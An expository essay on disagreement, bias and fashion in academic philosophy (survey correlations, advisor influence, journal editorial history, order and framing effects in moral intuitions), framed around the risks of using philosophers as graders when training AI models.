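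Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, drew on the 2009 survey to argue that philosophers have not converged on the truth about the big questions to the extent that scientists have. By "convergence" Chalmers means an increase in agreement over time, and the comparison is with mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The argument has two premises:

1. Philosophers' agreement on the big questions has increased less than agreement in those sciences.
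2. If so, philosophers have also converged less on the truth.

The second premise could fail if scientists had mostly converged on falsehoods, but Chalmers considers that unlikely. The argument depends mostly on the first premise. In 2009, more than 80% of respondents favored the same answer on only one of the 30 questions, and on 23 of them the leading answer had less than 60%.

Chalmers acknowledges that a single survey can't show whether agreement has increased. Ideally there would be similar surveys from 1809 and 1909, in the sciences as well as in philosophy. As a rough substitute, Chalmers compares progress in mathematics and philosophy since the early 1900s. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert listed 23 important unsolved problems, and by 2014 mathematicians had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven more. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the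 problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*.

Chalmers attributes philosophers' continuing disagreement to the premises of their arguments. Mathematicians start from axioms, and scientists from observations that others can repeat, so denying either means giving up a lot. Philosophers can usually deny a premise of an argument against their view without giving up much. They then refine the view to fit, and the disagreement becomes more sophisticated instead of ending.

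Chalmers argues that when philosophers are deeply divided on a big question, they don't collectively know the answer, though one of them may know it because of a good argument that others wrongly reject.

In *Philosophical Progress, Skepticism, and Disagreement*, Coliva and Doulas describe a debate about what people should do when they disagree with someone equally intelligent and well informed. The conciliatory view is that both should become less confident or suspend judgment, while the steadfast view is that a person who has reasoned correctly may sometimes hold firm, because the other has made a mistake. Even if the steadfast view is right, it is of little use to an AI developer, who can see that the graders disagree but would have to settle the philosophical question first to know which of them reasoned correctly and whose labels to trust.

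A developer could try to avoid this by rewarding conclusions only on smaller questions, where Chalmers thinks philosophers have converged, often on rejecting a specific theory. One of the best-known examples is the theory that knowledge is just true belief backed by a good reason, which is usually rejected because of cases like the stopped clock. Yet in 2020, 24% of the philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned toward that theory, and they would object if a developer marked it wrong.

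### Solved problems and reasonable disagreement

The philosopher Daniel Stoljar thinks philosophers have agreed on more than the surveys suggest. In *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, he distinguishes lasting topics, such as the relationship between mind and body, from the specific questions philosophers ask about them at a given time. He argues that philosophers have answered many of the old questions, but that this is easy to miss because they have moved on to new questions about the same topics.

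One of Stoljar's examples is David Hume's problem of induction, which we can set out as three claims:

1. A belief about the world is reasonable only if it comes from perception or follows logically from what we have perceived.
2. Beliefs about the future do neither.
3. Some beliefs about the future are reasonable.

These can't all be true. Hume gave up the third claim and concluded that it is never rational to infer the future from the past. Most philosophers now reject the first instead, since evidence can make a belief probable without proving it. Stoljar concludes that philosophers have solved the problem as Hume posed it, though they still discuss induction. Similarly, René Descartes argued that the mind can't be physical, but his argument assumed that matter is only extension in space, which later philosophers and scientists rejected.

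Stoljar also argues on Oxford University Press's blog (*Philosophy*, 2018) that people in every field disagree about the questions they are currently working on, so a survey of current questions is bound to find disagreement. Chalmers tries to avoid this problem by measuring convergence on questions that were already big at the start of a period, but the PhilPapers Survey mostly doesn't do that.

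Critics doubt that Stoljar's examples are as settled as they seem. Coliva and Doulas question whether all philosophers have agreed that Descartes was wrong about matter, and add that if science refuted Descartes, philosophy may not deserve the credit. A reply to Stoljar, *Is There Progress in Philosophy? The Case for Taking History Seriously*, argues that some controversies about the mind have stayed essentially the same since the 17th century.

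If Stoljar is right, developers have some settled answers to grade models against. For example, they could penalize a model for assuming that a belief is reasonable only if the evidence proves it, and few philosophers would object. But a model can already learn these answers from textbooks, and users are more likely to ask about open questions, such as whether the mind is physical, than settled ones, such as whether matter is pure extension. Developers can't use Stoljar's argument to decide which answers to the open questions to reward.

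Other philosophers accept that disagreement is widespread but deny that anyone has to be at fault. Of the roughly 1,000 respondents who answered the question in 2020, 70% accepted or leaned toward the view that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, while 19% took the opposite view. If the majority is right, a philosopher can hold a minority view without having reasoned badly, though the view may still be wrong. For example, two detectives with the same evidence might reasonably suspect different people, even though only one suspect is guilty.

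This disagreement is a reason for developers not to reward particular conclusions on questions like moral realism. If a model can reasonably argue for or against realism, rewarding realism would penalize some good reasoning. Training might also make the model sound more certain than its arguments justify, because graders who share its conclusion would have little reason to object.

Philosophers also disagree about what philosophy is for. *Disagreement, progress, and the goal of philosophy* objects that the argument from disagreement assumes philosophers mainly aim to find true answers. In the 2020 survey, 56% of respondents chose understanding as the most important aim of philosophy, and 42% chose truth or knowledge, with some choosing both. A developer who wanted a model to promote understanding could reward it for explaining the strongest case on each side. That would avoid taking sides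 on moral realism but give the model no incentive to work out which side is right.

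## Doctoral program, advisor and personality as predictors of views

Factors that predict philosophers' views matter when hiring them as graders. If views depend on where philosophers studied, a developer that recruits from a few well-known universities could unintentionally favor certain conclusions. Researchers have tested whether philosophers' views vary with country, age, gender, personality, politics and religion. Most of the links they found are weak, and the strongest involve religion.

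### Country, age and gender

Researchers usually report these links as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. *What do philosophers believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers's report on the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, gives an example of a correlation of about 0.2. Naturalists, roughly, want philosophy to stay close to natural science. They made up 70% of the philosophers who think moral judgments express attitudes rather than beliefs, and 52% of those who think moral judgments express beliefs.

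Suppose philosophers are evenly split on a question, and half of them trained in one country. If the correlation between training there and holding a particular view is 0.2, 60% of that country's graduates would hold the view, compared with 40% of everyone else. That is a sizable difference between groups, but two philosophers from the same group would be only slightly more likely to agree than two picked from the whole profession, at 52% (0.6² + 0.4²) rather than 50%.

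Most of the correlations in the two PhilPapers surveys are about this size or smaller. The table lists some of the strongest. A minus sign means the group is less likely to hold the view, and a dash means the correlation is not in the published tables.

| Characteristic | View | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate from the UK | Knowledge can't be analyzed | Not asked | 0.20 |
| Doctorate from the US | There are objective moral facts | – | 0.13 |
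| Doctorate from Europe outside the UK | There are objective moral facts | – | −0.14 |
| US nationality | There is a god | – | 0.15 |
| European nationality | Capital punishment is permissible | Not asked | −0.19 |
| Job in the UK | Seeing a thing and hallucinating it are fundamentally different | 0.20 | – |
| Female | Divert the runaway trolley | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| Born later | Veganism | Not asked | 0.27 |
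| Born later | Laws of nature are just patterns in what happens | 0.15 | – |

The published tables for 2009 used the country where philosophers worked. Bourget and Chalmers note that using the country where philosophers earned their doctorates gave fairly similar results.

Some of these links are probably real, because they appeared in both the 2009 and 2020 surveys. Women were less likely to divert the trolley both times. The British view of perception also reappeared in 2020, when holding it had a correlation of 0.15 with having a UK doctorate. But none of the strongest age correlations from 2009 was among the strongest in 2020. That change may not mean much, because the second survey covered many more departments and added topics such as eating meat.

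Even the links that lasted don't show what causes them. Bourget and Chalmers warn that researchers often consider correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 too weak to support conclusions about mechanisms.

The 2020 survey asked which university had awarded each philosopher's doctorate, but the published tables group the answers by region, so they can't show whether Princeton's graduates think differently from Pittsburgh's. If graduates of different programs tend to hold strongly opposing views, those differences could cancel out in a national average.

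### Religion, politics and personality

The psychologist and philosopher William James thought that temperament shaped philosophers' conclusions more than their arguments did. Yaden and Anderson, in *The psychology of philosophy*, tested this idea on 314 professional philosophers, mostly professors. They answered the 30 questions from the 2009 survey, along with questions about their personality, mental health, politics and life experiences.

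Yaden and Anderson predicted that agreeable and conscientious philosophers would be more likely to hold a group of views that includes belief in God and in a non-physical mind. The correlations were 0.07 and 0.06, too small to distinguish from chance. They then compared each trait with 70 philosophical positions. With so many comparisons, some will look significant by luck, so they multiplied each p-value (the probability of getting a result at least that strong by chance) by 70 before judging significance. No link between these positions and age, gender, ethnicity, income or any of the five standard personality traits was significant after this correction.

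Several other links did pass:

| Characteristic | View | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Life-changing religious experience | There is a god | 0.63 |
| Life-changing religious experience | The mind is physical | −0.45 |
| Right-leaning politics | There is a god | 0.32 |
| Interest in numerical information | The best ethical theory looks only at consequences | 0.22 |
| Analytic tradition | There is an external world that we can know about | 0.24 |
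| Satisfaction with life | There is no free will | −0.24 |
| Use of psychedelics | There are objective moral facts | −0.21 |

The strict test makes these results more trustworthy, but it also makes weak links easier to miss. With 314 people, a correlation had to reach about 0.19 to pass. The correlation between gender and answers to the trolley problem in the PhilPapers surveys was 0.13 or 0.14, so Yaden and Anderson would probably have missed it. They also measured each personality trait with two questions, and a rough measure tends to make a real link look weaker. Their study is good evidence that personality isn't a strong predictor of philosophers' views, but it can't rule out a weak one.

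Some of the links between traits and views may also overlap. When Yaden and Anderson put all the traits into one statistical model, religiosity was by far the best predictor of the group of views about God, the mind and free will, though politics and religious experience still predicted them. They added this analysis at a referee's request and advise readers to treat it with caution.

Yaden and Anderson surveyed each philosopher once, so they can't tell whether philosophers' life experiences influenced their views or the reverse. A commenter on Daily Nous' *What Predicts Professional Philosophers' Views?* pointed out that the views could come first. Someone who concludes that nobody has free will may find life less satisfying as a result, and someone who already believes in God may describe as religious an experience that an atheist would describe differently.

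The link with religion matters to a developer whatever its cause. In the evenly split example above, a correlation of 0.63 would give two philosophers from the same group a 70% chance of agreeing, up from 50%.

In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) asked philosophers of religion what role factors such as upbringing and education play in their work. De Cruz concluded that these factors definitely influence philosophers' views and, more tentatively, that this should worry us. People's own accounts can suggest how an influence works, but they can't establish how large it is. A philosopher raised in a religious family may overestimate the effect of that upbringing or fail to notice it.

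### Careful thinkers and trained ones

We might hope that philosophers' views depend on how carefully they think. Byrd (2022), in *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, looked for such a link in two studies with 1,299 participants, slightly under half of whom had a philosophy PhD or were working toward one. Byrd measured reflection with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

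The second study used a longer and less familiar set of puzzles. People who solved more of them were less likely to believe in God (a correlation of −0.35) and more likely to think that the mind is physical (0.29) and that science describes the world as it really is (0.23).

Most of the links Byrd found faded after controls for education, personality, age, gender, mathematical ability and open-mindedness. The link with the view that the mind is physical shrank to 0.09, which could easily be chance. Falling for the tempting answers still predicted belief in God, and solving the puzzles still predicted realism about science. But nearly every answer was either the tempting one or the right one, so one score almost determined the other. That makes it hard to tell how much each contributes in a model that includes both.

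Personality added little predictive power. Several traits predicted some views, but the largest coefficient was 0.13, linking agreeableness to favoring economic equality over individual liberty. Yaden and Anderson likewise found no strong links between personality and philosophers' views. Byrd's 13 measures together explained about 17% of the variation in belief in God and 9% in views about the mind.

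Philosophical training seemed to matter more for some questions. With the same controls, people with a philosophy PhD, or working toward one, were more likely to think that a person's identity over time is psychological rather than physical (0.28). However, Byrd asked this group the questions in technical language and gave everyone else a plain translation, so some of the apparent effect of training might come from the wording. Comparing philosophers with other people also can't explain why philosophers disagree with each other.

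### Do students agree with their advisors?

A doctoral student in philosophy works for years under one main advisor, who reads drafts, suggests what to study and recommends the student to employers. The advisor may therefore influence the student's views more than any other person does, but none of the correlations above compares philosophers' views with their advisors' views.

After the philosopher Jason Brennan claimed in a post that advisors probably have a strong influence on their students' views, a critic asked for evidence. Brennan replied in *Advisor Influence vs Reliability*, published on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians in 2020, that the claim had seemed too obvious to need any, and that he knew of no study that had tested it. He wrote that students and advisors do seem to agree a lot, but that it is hard to know why.

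One explanation is selection, meaning that students choose advisors who already share their views. A moral realist, who believes in objective moral facts, may apply to a department known for defending that position. The other explanation is treatment, meaning that advisors change their students' views, as when an undecided student becomes a moral realist because the advisor is one.

Brennan argues that we should worry in either case. If students select like-minded advisors, they settled on their views while they were still bad at philosophy, and then spent years learning to defend them. If advisors change students' minds, a student's views depend on who happened to be teaching. Social pressure may play a part, and the student will probably hear better arguments for the advisor's position than against it. Brennan adds a political theorist's point that advisors tend to write stronger letters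 for disciples than for students who disagree with them. Dissenters might then be less likely to get jobs, and the profession's views would become more like those of its advisors even if no student changed their mind.

This argument shows why a developer shouldn't count an advisor and a former student as two independent judges. If they agree that an essay's conclusion is right, the second opinion may add very little to the first. The argument doesn't show that the resulting views are wrong, since a beginner can have good reasons for a view and an advisor can persuade a student with a sound argument.

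To separate the two explanations, researchers would need records of what students believed before they met their advisors. Suppose 70% of moral realists' students are realists when they graduate, compared with 50% of other advisors' students. If the gap was already 15 points when the students arrived, selection explains most of it, and the advisors could have added about 5 points. Researchers would also have to follow students who drop out or leave the profession, because the departure of dissenters could otherwise be mistaken for persuasion.

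Even then, students who choose a realist advisor might have been moving toward realism anyway. A better test would use cases where a professor retires or changes jobs just after students have enrolled to work with them. Those students chose the advisor but didn't get the training, so researchers could compare them with similar students whose advisors stayed. Departments admit few doctoral students each year, so the study would need many departments and several years of data.

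### Hiring from a few programs

The influence of a single program matters more if some programs supply many more graders than others, as they probably would. Of the roughly 1,250 respondents to the 2020 PhilPapers Survey who gave the country of their doctorate, 67% named the US and 13% the UK. Those shares are higher than among philosophers worldwide, but an English-speaking AI company would probably recruit from much the same group as the survey's respondents.

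Hunter Wapman and colleagues reported in 2022 that about 20% of US universities had trained 80% of the US-educated professors at the country's PhD-granting institutions. They studied hiring across all academic fields, and philosophy could be more or less concentrated than the average field.

A developer might concentrate its pool of graders further by looking for prestigious degrees or asking its first graders to recommend friends. Suppose half of its graders come from one program where 80% accept some thesis, and the others come from programs where opinion is evenly split. Then 65% of the pool accepts the thesis. If each grader votes for the answer that shares their conclusion, answers that defend the thesis will score ln(65 / 35) ≈ 0.62 points higher than answers that reject it. The two would tie if all the graders came from the evenly split programs.

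No published figures show that any program is this uniform, but a developer could easily check by asking graders where they studied, who advised them and what they think about the main questions. It could then limit how many graders came from any one program, or weight each program equally.

### Oxford, Harvard and an accident of biography

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the best-known example of a program's influence. It concerns the distinction between analytic truths, which are true because of what the words mean, and synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is. "All bachelors are unmarried" is supposed to be analytic, and "all bachelors are under nine feet tall" synthetic. W. V. Quine, who taught at Harvard, argued that there is no sharp distinction between the two.

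Cohen had studied at Oxford and accepted the analytic/synthetic distinction. He noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept it, while those from Harvard tended to reject it. Harvard's students were no less intelligent and had read the same arguments. Cohen concluded that he would probably have rejected the distinction if he had gone to Harvard. This disturbed him, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think that the distinction is real.

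The PhilPapers surveys provide only weak evidence of a lasting national divide. In 2009, philosophers working in the UK were slightly more likely to accept the distinction (a correlation of 0.12), and those in the US were slightly more likely to reject it (0.09). In 2020, views on the distinction were not among those most strongly correlated with country. But Cohen was talking about two universities in the 1960s, which could have differed greatly even if their countries did not differ much.

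Roger White argues that learning what caused a belief gives someone in Cohen's position less reason to lose confidence than it seems to. Every belief has causes, and many of them, such as having had a good teacher, are harmless. White attributes much of the discomfort to something else the discovery reveals, such as disagreement with people who are just as well informed. Cohen could have felt the same discomfort by meeting a few Harvard graduates who disagreed with him, without thinking about his own education.

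Katia Vavova proposes a test that separates harmless influences on belief from worrying ones. Discovering an influence should lower people's confidence in a belief to the extent that it gives them good independent reason to think they are mistaken. "Independent" means that they can't rely on the disputed belief, or the reasoning behind it, when judging whether they are mistaken. If you learn that someone gave you a drug that makes people bad at arithmetic, you have a good reason to doubt your sums, even if they still look right to you. Learning only that you would have believed something else if your life had gone differently is not enough.

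This test's implications for Cohen are less clear. If he sets aside his own arguments about the distinction, he seems to have no reason to trust Oxford's teaching over Harvard's. But if he sets aside too much of what he knows about good reasoning, he loses any basis for thinking he has made a mistake.

Adam Elga and Joshua Schechter have debated a related problem about people who became reasonable by luck. Finding a useful book by chance seems harmless, because anyone can check what it says. Checking is harder if chance also determined how a person weighs evidence, because the person has to check using the same habits of thought.

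A developer needs to know how much evidence a grader's verdict provides about the right answer, which is a simpler question than what Cohen should believe. The answer depends on how much more likely the grader's training makes people to accept a claim when it is true than when it is false. Suppose 80% of a program's graduates would accept the distinction if it were real, and 80% would still accept it if it were not. Then a graduate's acceptance provides no evidence either way. If only 40% would accept it in the second case, each acceptance would double the odds that the distinction is real.

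### Good training also makes people agree

A philosopher can reply to Cohen that one of the two departments may have taught its students better, and that their agreement is a sign of its success, because effective teaching should make students' views more alike. Chemistry students who learn from the same professor come to agree about chemistry, for example, and we don't conclude that the professor has indoctrinated them.

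The chemistry students, however, would have learned much the same things at a rival university. Good training should lead students in different programs toward the same answers, while indoctrination should lead them toward whatever their own program favors. The pattern Cohen described is closer to indoctrination. It doesn't show which department was at fault, but they can't both have led their students to the truth about the distinction.

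To help distinguish good training from indoctrination, researchers could give graduates arguments with deliberate mistakes, some supporting their program's favored view and some opposing it. Well-trained graduates should find the mistakes about equally often in both, while indoctrinated ones would find more in arguments for the other side. Researchers could also ask graduates to explain the rival view, then ask its supporters whether the explanation was fair. If graduates changed their minds soon after moving to a department with different views, this would suggest that social pressure had kept them from changing their minds earlier, though they might also have heard better arguments in the new department.

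Some evidence links philosophical training to general reasoning skill. Among participants with advanced training in philosophy, Byrd found that those who had studied it longer solved more of the reflection puzzles and gave fewer of the tempting wrong answers. Here too, selection may explain the result, since careful thinkers may be more likely to stay in philosophy. The puzzles also have known answers, and someone who solves them may still accept a weak argument for a thesis that everyone in their department believes.

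## How journals' preferences have changed over time

Philosophers' opinions changed little between 2009 and 2020, but eleven years is a short time in philosophy. Over the past century, whole schools of thought have disappeared from the leading journals. Developers have some reason to trust what philosophers admire today if those schools disappeared because philosophers found better arguments. But if editors and readers just lost interest, some of today's preferences are probably fashion too.

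### How idealism left *Mind*

In the early 1920s, many British philosophers were idealists, who believed that reality is ultimately mental. Absolute idealists thought of it as a single mind-like whole, and pluralistic idealists as a community of minds. G. E. Moore, one of idealism's best-known critics, became editor of the British journal *Mind* in 1921 and claimed to continue its policy of treating all schools of philosophy impartially.

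In *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy*, Katzav and Vaesen (2017) sorted the full-length papers in *Mind* by approach. In G. E. Moore's first four years as editor, the journal published work from all the main British schools. But from 1926 until at least 1940, they found no papers in favor of pluralistic idealism and only three in favor of absolute idealism. The journal also published fewer papers in philosophical psychology, which tries to solve philosophical problems by analyzing how the mind works. There were at least 12 in the four years ending in 1923, but only eight in the 14 years from 1926.

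Katzav and Vaesen blame Moore, the editor, because the change was sudden and he decided almost alone which submissions to publish. Idealists were still writing, and other British journals, such as *Philosophy*, continued to publish them. Most criticism of idealism in *Mind* in the 1930s went unanswered, so idealists had not lost a debate there. When Gilbert Ryle attacked R. G. Collingwood's views in *Mind* in 1935, Collingwood replied in private letters and wrote that no editor would consider publishing the reply.

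Ryle succeeded Moore in the late 1940s and also reviewed submissions almost alone. He mostly kept idealism out, rarely accepted papers much longer than 20 pages and sharply reduced the space for the history of philosophy. Katzav and Vaesen think the length limit favored small, self-contained problems over grand systems. If so, a seemingly neutral word limit on AI answers could also favor one kind of philosophy.

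A similar change happened in the United States around the same time. In *On the emergence of American analytic philosophy* (2017), Katzav and Vaesen classified papers in *The Philosophical Review*, whose editors all came from Cornell University. "Speculative" papers made broad claims about the universe or human nature, while "critical" papers, which include analytic philosophy, mostly analyzed language, logic or existing knowledge.

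| Approach | 1944–47 | 1950–55 |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative | 50% | 10% |
| Critical (almost all analytic by the 1950s) | 30% | 65% |
| Historical | 20% | 25% |

They attribute the change mainly to new editors at Cornell, who were less open to other approaches than their predecessors.

### Bias or better standards?

These figures cover what the journals published, not what they received. Idealists who knew Moore's views may have sent their best work elsewhere, and the papers that Moore rejected may have been bad. Readers raised the second possibility in the comments on Daily Nous' *Quality Control, Methodological Bias, and Persistent Disagreement in Philosophy*. One suggested that Moore might simply have recognized nonsense, and argued that philosophers now demand more clarity and that this is an improvement.

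Another reader pointed to Moore's attack on Edvard Westermarck, who thought that moral judgments express emotions. The reader considered Moore's arguments weak and noted that similar views are flourishing today, though few philosophers have heard of Westermarck.

Katzav and Vaesen reply that philosophers have never agreed that any method reliably answers their main questions, so editors have no neutral reason to prefer one. That seems too strong, because an editor can recognize a muddled argument without having a method for finding the truth. But it is hard to believe that nearly every idealist paper for 15 years was too muddled to publish, when editors of other respected journals disagreed. Without the rejected manuscripts, nobody can tell how much of the change was due to quality. Whatever the reason, a reward model trained on *Mind*'s acceptances from the 1930s would have learned to score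 idealism low.

Philosophy changed partly because of editors and partly because different people joined the profession. *The Analytic Turn in American Philosophy*, a two-part study of Princeton, Yale and Columbia, found that senior philosophers tried to promote "humanistic" philosophy while their students preferred more scientific kinds. Analytic philosophy grew anyway, and the second part describes how it took hold after its fiercest opponents retired. The students may have recognized better work or followed a trend of their own.

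### Counting words in 32,000 articles

In *A History of Philosophy Journals, Volume 1*, Weatherson used a computer program called a topic model to study what twelve leading English-language journals published between 1876 and 2013. Reading it all would take about 16 years of full-time work at an article an hour. The program starts with the number of times each word appears in each article, ignoring word order, and looks for groups of words that tend to appear in the same articles.

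Weatherson set the number of groups, or topics, at 90 and named each one based on its typical words and articles. For example, the topic with "Descartes", "Spinoza" and "substance" became "early modern". The model gives every article a probability of belonging to each topic. A topic's share of a journal in a given year is its average probability across the articles the journal published that year. *The Philosophical Review* published 11 articles in 1999. The model gave one about Descartes a 60% probability of being early modern, one about Locke 42%, two about Leibniz 40% and 22%, and the other seven 4% or less each. The 11 probabilities add up to about 1.68, so the topic's share was 1.68 / 11 ≈ 15%.

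Idealism was one of the largest topics before the First World War, but it later disappeared. Another large topic was the verification principle, the central claim of the logical positivist movement. Weatherson dates that discussion from about 1936 to 1980.

The final model did not clearly show the change at *The Philosophical Review*, although many earlier versions had. Weatherson therefore counted uses of 24 words directly, including "idealism", "consciousness" and "democracy", and found that the journal used them much less after about 1950. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because he took the words from topics that had already declined in the journal according to a smaller model. Weatherson accepts that the change was real but doesn't think it was bad. He also sees little sign that Moore steered *Mind* toward his own kind of philosophy, though Moore could still have kept idealists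 out.

In a topic model, a change in style can look like a change in subject, as Weatherson acknowledges. The clearest example is the topic he called "ordinary language", after a movement that flourished in Britain after the Second World War. Its typical words include "surely", "really" and "perhaps", which philosophers can use on any subject. One of the articles that best fit the topic is a joke guide to building an "electronic brain" by gluing "YES" and "NO" to a coin. The topic's share was highest in 1884, some 60 years before the movement began to flourish.

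Even a perfect topic model could not separate merit from fashion, because a topic might decline in the same way whether philosophers refuted it or got bored with it. The model also includes only articles that journals accepted.

### Attention often comes late

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Discussion Arcs for Topics and Philosophers*, searched the titles, abstracts and keywords of philosophy articles published since 1940. Discussion of "Twin Earth" peaked in the 1990s. Hilary Putnam used this imaginary planet, where the liquid that people call "water" is not H₂O, to argue in 1975 that what our words mean depends partly on our surroundings. Discussion of the logician Gottlob Frege peaked in the early 1980s, more than 50 years after his death.

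The arguments had not changed in the meantime. Philosophers may have needed decades to see the arguments' importance, or the later interest may have been partly fashion. Either way, a grader who scored ideas by how much philosophers were discussing them would have given the same idea very different scores in 1978 and 1995.

Citations have similar problems. Healy's *Lewis and the Women* (2013) ranks the works that leading philosophy journals cite most, and at least 11 of the top 200 are by David Lewis. Lewis may have deserved this, but philosophers also cite what they expect referees to know, so a popular author can become more popular without new evidence of merit.

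### Famous rejections

Some papers that journals rejected later became very influential. In a well-documented case from economics, three journals rejected George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'", two of them as trivial. The paper explains how the used-car market can break down when sellers know more than buyers about the cars' quality. Another journal published it in 1970, and Akerlof shared a Nobel Prize in 2001 for the work. In philosophy, three journals reportedly rejected Andy Clark and David Chalmers's "The Extended Mind", which argues that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. *Analysis* published it in 1998, and it became one of the best-known papers in the philosophy of mind.

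These cases show that referees can miss important work, but not how often they do. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, 20 of which will eventually be influential, and accepts 80, including 12 of those 20. It has accepted 60% of the influential papers and only 7% of the others (68 of 980), while a journal that chose 80 at random would have accepted one or two of the 20. Critics could still list eight embarrassing rejections. To judge the referees, we would also need to count the papers they were right to reject.

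Such a count could still make referees look better than they are. It would leave out good papers that no journal published, since those are unlikely to become influential, and replies that were never submitted, like Collingwood's. A paper can also be influential without being insightful, and philosophers still disagree about whether Clark and Chalmers were right.

### Did anyone refute it?

One way to distinguish progress from fashion is to look at how a topic declined. If philosophers made progress, we should find a published objection to the topic's central claim from before the decline, and defenders who had a chance to answer it but had to give ground. If philosophers stopped discussing the topic without such an exchange, fashion is a more likely explanation, unless they had already answered the question. By this test, idealism's disappearance from *Mind* looks more like fashion. In 1948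 Wilfrid Sellars repeated a saying that a philosophical system "is not refuted, but becomes ignored".

Most of the verification principle's decline looks like progress, though some philosophers still defend versions of it. Roughly, the principle was that a claim about the world is meaningful only if observation could verify it. Critics pointed out that nobody can conclusively verify even "all copper expands when heated", because nobody can check every piece of copper. *Verificationism Revisited* describes how the positivists soon weakened the principle to require only that observation could count for or against a claim. Critics then showed that some of the weaker versions counted almost any sentence as meaningful. Weatherson notes that by 1951 defenders were revising the principle to fix one problem at a time.

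Ordinary language philosophy is a harder case. Its supporters thought that close attention to everyday speech could solve or dissolve philosophical problems. In 1949, for example, Norman Malcolm criticized Moore's reply to people who doubt that we can know anything about the world. Moore had held up his hands and said that he knew they were there. Malcolm objected that nobody normally talks like that, so Moore was misusing "know".

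In *A quantitative history of ordinary language philosophy*, Porter and Hansen (2023) used the topic model only to find candidate articles, which they then read, because the model partly tracks style. They identified 402 articles that practiced or criticized ordinary language philosophy. The number of these articles published rose steeply after the Second World War, was highest from 1950 to 1965 and had fallen sharply by the early 1970s.

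The timing of the decline is consistent with ordinary language philosophy having been refuted. In 1961 Paul Grice published an early version of what became the standard objection, that a remark can be odd and still be true. "I know I have hands" may sound strange only because it is too obvious to be worth saying. Others had made similar objections in the late 1950s. An editor's preferences can't easily explain the decline, because Ryle, a leading member of the movement, was still editing *Mind* when the decline began.

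Philosophers should have debated Grice's objection at the time, but mostly they didn't. The most sustained reply that Porter and Hansen found in these journals appeared in 1991, long after most philosophers had moved on. Since the 1990s, philosophers have again used everyday speech as evidence about knowledge, for example to argue that the standards for "knowing" something depend on the conversation. This time both sides take Grice's objection into account.

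The revival suggests that Grice had refuted only the inference from "nobody would say that" to "that is false or meaningless", not the whole approach. A philosopher grading essays in 1975 might have marked down every argument from everyday speech, in some cases because of Grice's objection and in others only because tastes had changed.

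## Experiments on philosophers' judgments about cases

Researchers can show philosophers two versions of a case that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the wording, and compare their verdicts. If the verdicts differ by more than chance would explain, the detail must have influenced some of them. Researchers can't run a similar experiment to find out which arguments 20th-century philosophers would have admired under different editors.

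Philosophers use judgments about cases as evidence. In one famous case, a doctor could save five patients by killing a healthy person and transplanting the organs. Most people immediately feel this would be wrong. Philosophers call such a reaction an intuition, and many count this one as evidence against theories that require us to always save the most lives. A philosopher grading a model's answer about ethics would probably test the answer's principles against cases in the same way, so the grades could be unstable if the philosopher's intuitions are.

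### Trolley problems in two orders

Many of the experiments use trolley problems like the one in the PhilPapers Survey. In the Switch case, someone can divert a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. In the Push case, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of the boxcar. People generally judge pushing the hiker more harshly than diverting the boxcar. Some philosophers justify this difference with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using a person's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing a death as a side effect.

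Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of cases like these to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and varied which case came first. *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) reports that 54% of the philosophers rated Switch and Push as morally equivalent when Switch came first, compared with 73% when Push came first. Among those with PhDs in ethics, the figures were 50% and 75%. The shift was about the same size among non-philosophers.

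*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a second experiment, which looked for conditions in which philosophers would do better. It recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Ratings of Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came after Push or a similar case, so the order moved the average from the good side of the scale to the bad side. This shift was about 0.6 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings were spread. Ratings of Push moved by only 0.3 points.

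These averages combine philosophers and other academics, but philosophers were no less affected. The experiment was large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference between the two groups.

Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They typically spent 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the other participants, but the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. The order effect was also no smaller among philosophers who already knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it or said they had a stable opinion about it. Among professors specializing in ethics, the share who rated the two cases equally rose from 26% with Switch first to 56% with Switch second. For other philosophers, it rose from 42% to 52%. The difference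 between ethicists and other philosophers could be due to chance, and comparisons between small groups of philosophers are less reliable than the main result.

A change in verdict can be reasonable. Someone who has just condemned Push may notice that Switch also involves killing one person to save five, and so judge Switch more harshly. Horne and Livengood have distinguished this updating from a true order effect, in which the order of the material changes people's answers even though they see all of it before answering. The distinction matters for deciding whether philosophers are irrational, but updating and order effects are both a problem for a developer, because the same action gets a different score depending on what the grader read first.

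### "Saved" and "die"

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also used a choice made famous by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts. Some participants read that program A will save 200 people for certain, while program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Others read about the same programs in terms of deaths, so that under program A, 600 people will die.

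On the first such case they saw, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the question was about people being saved, and 79% chose it when the question was about people dying. Among other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%. Philosophers who said they were familiar with such framing effects were apparently no better at resisting them.

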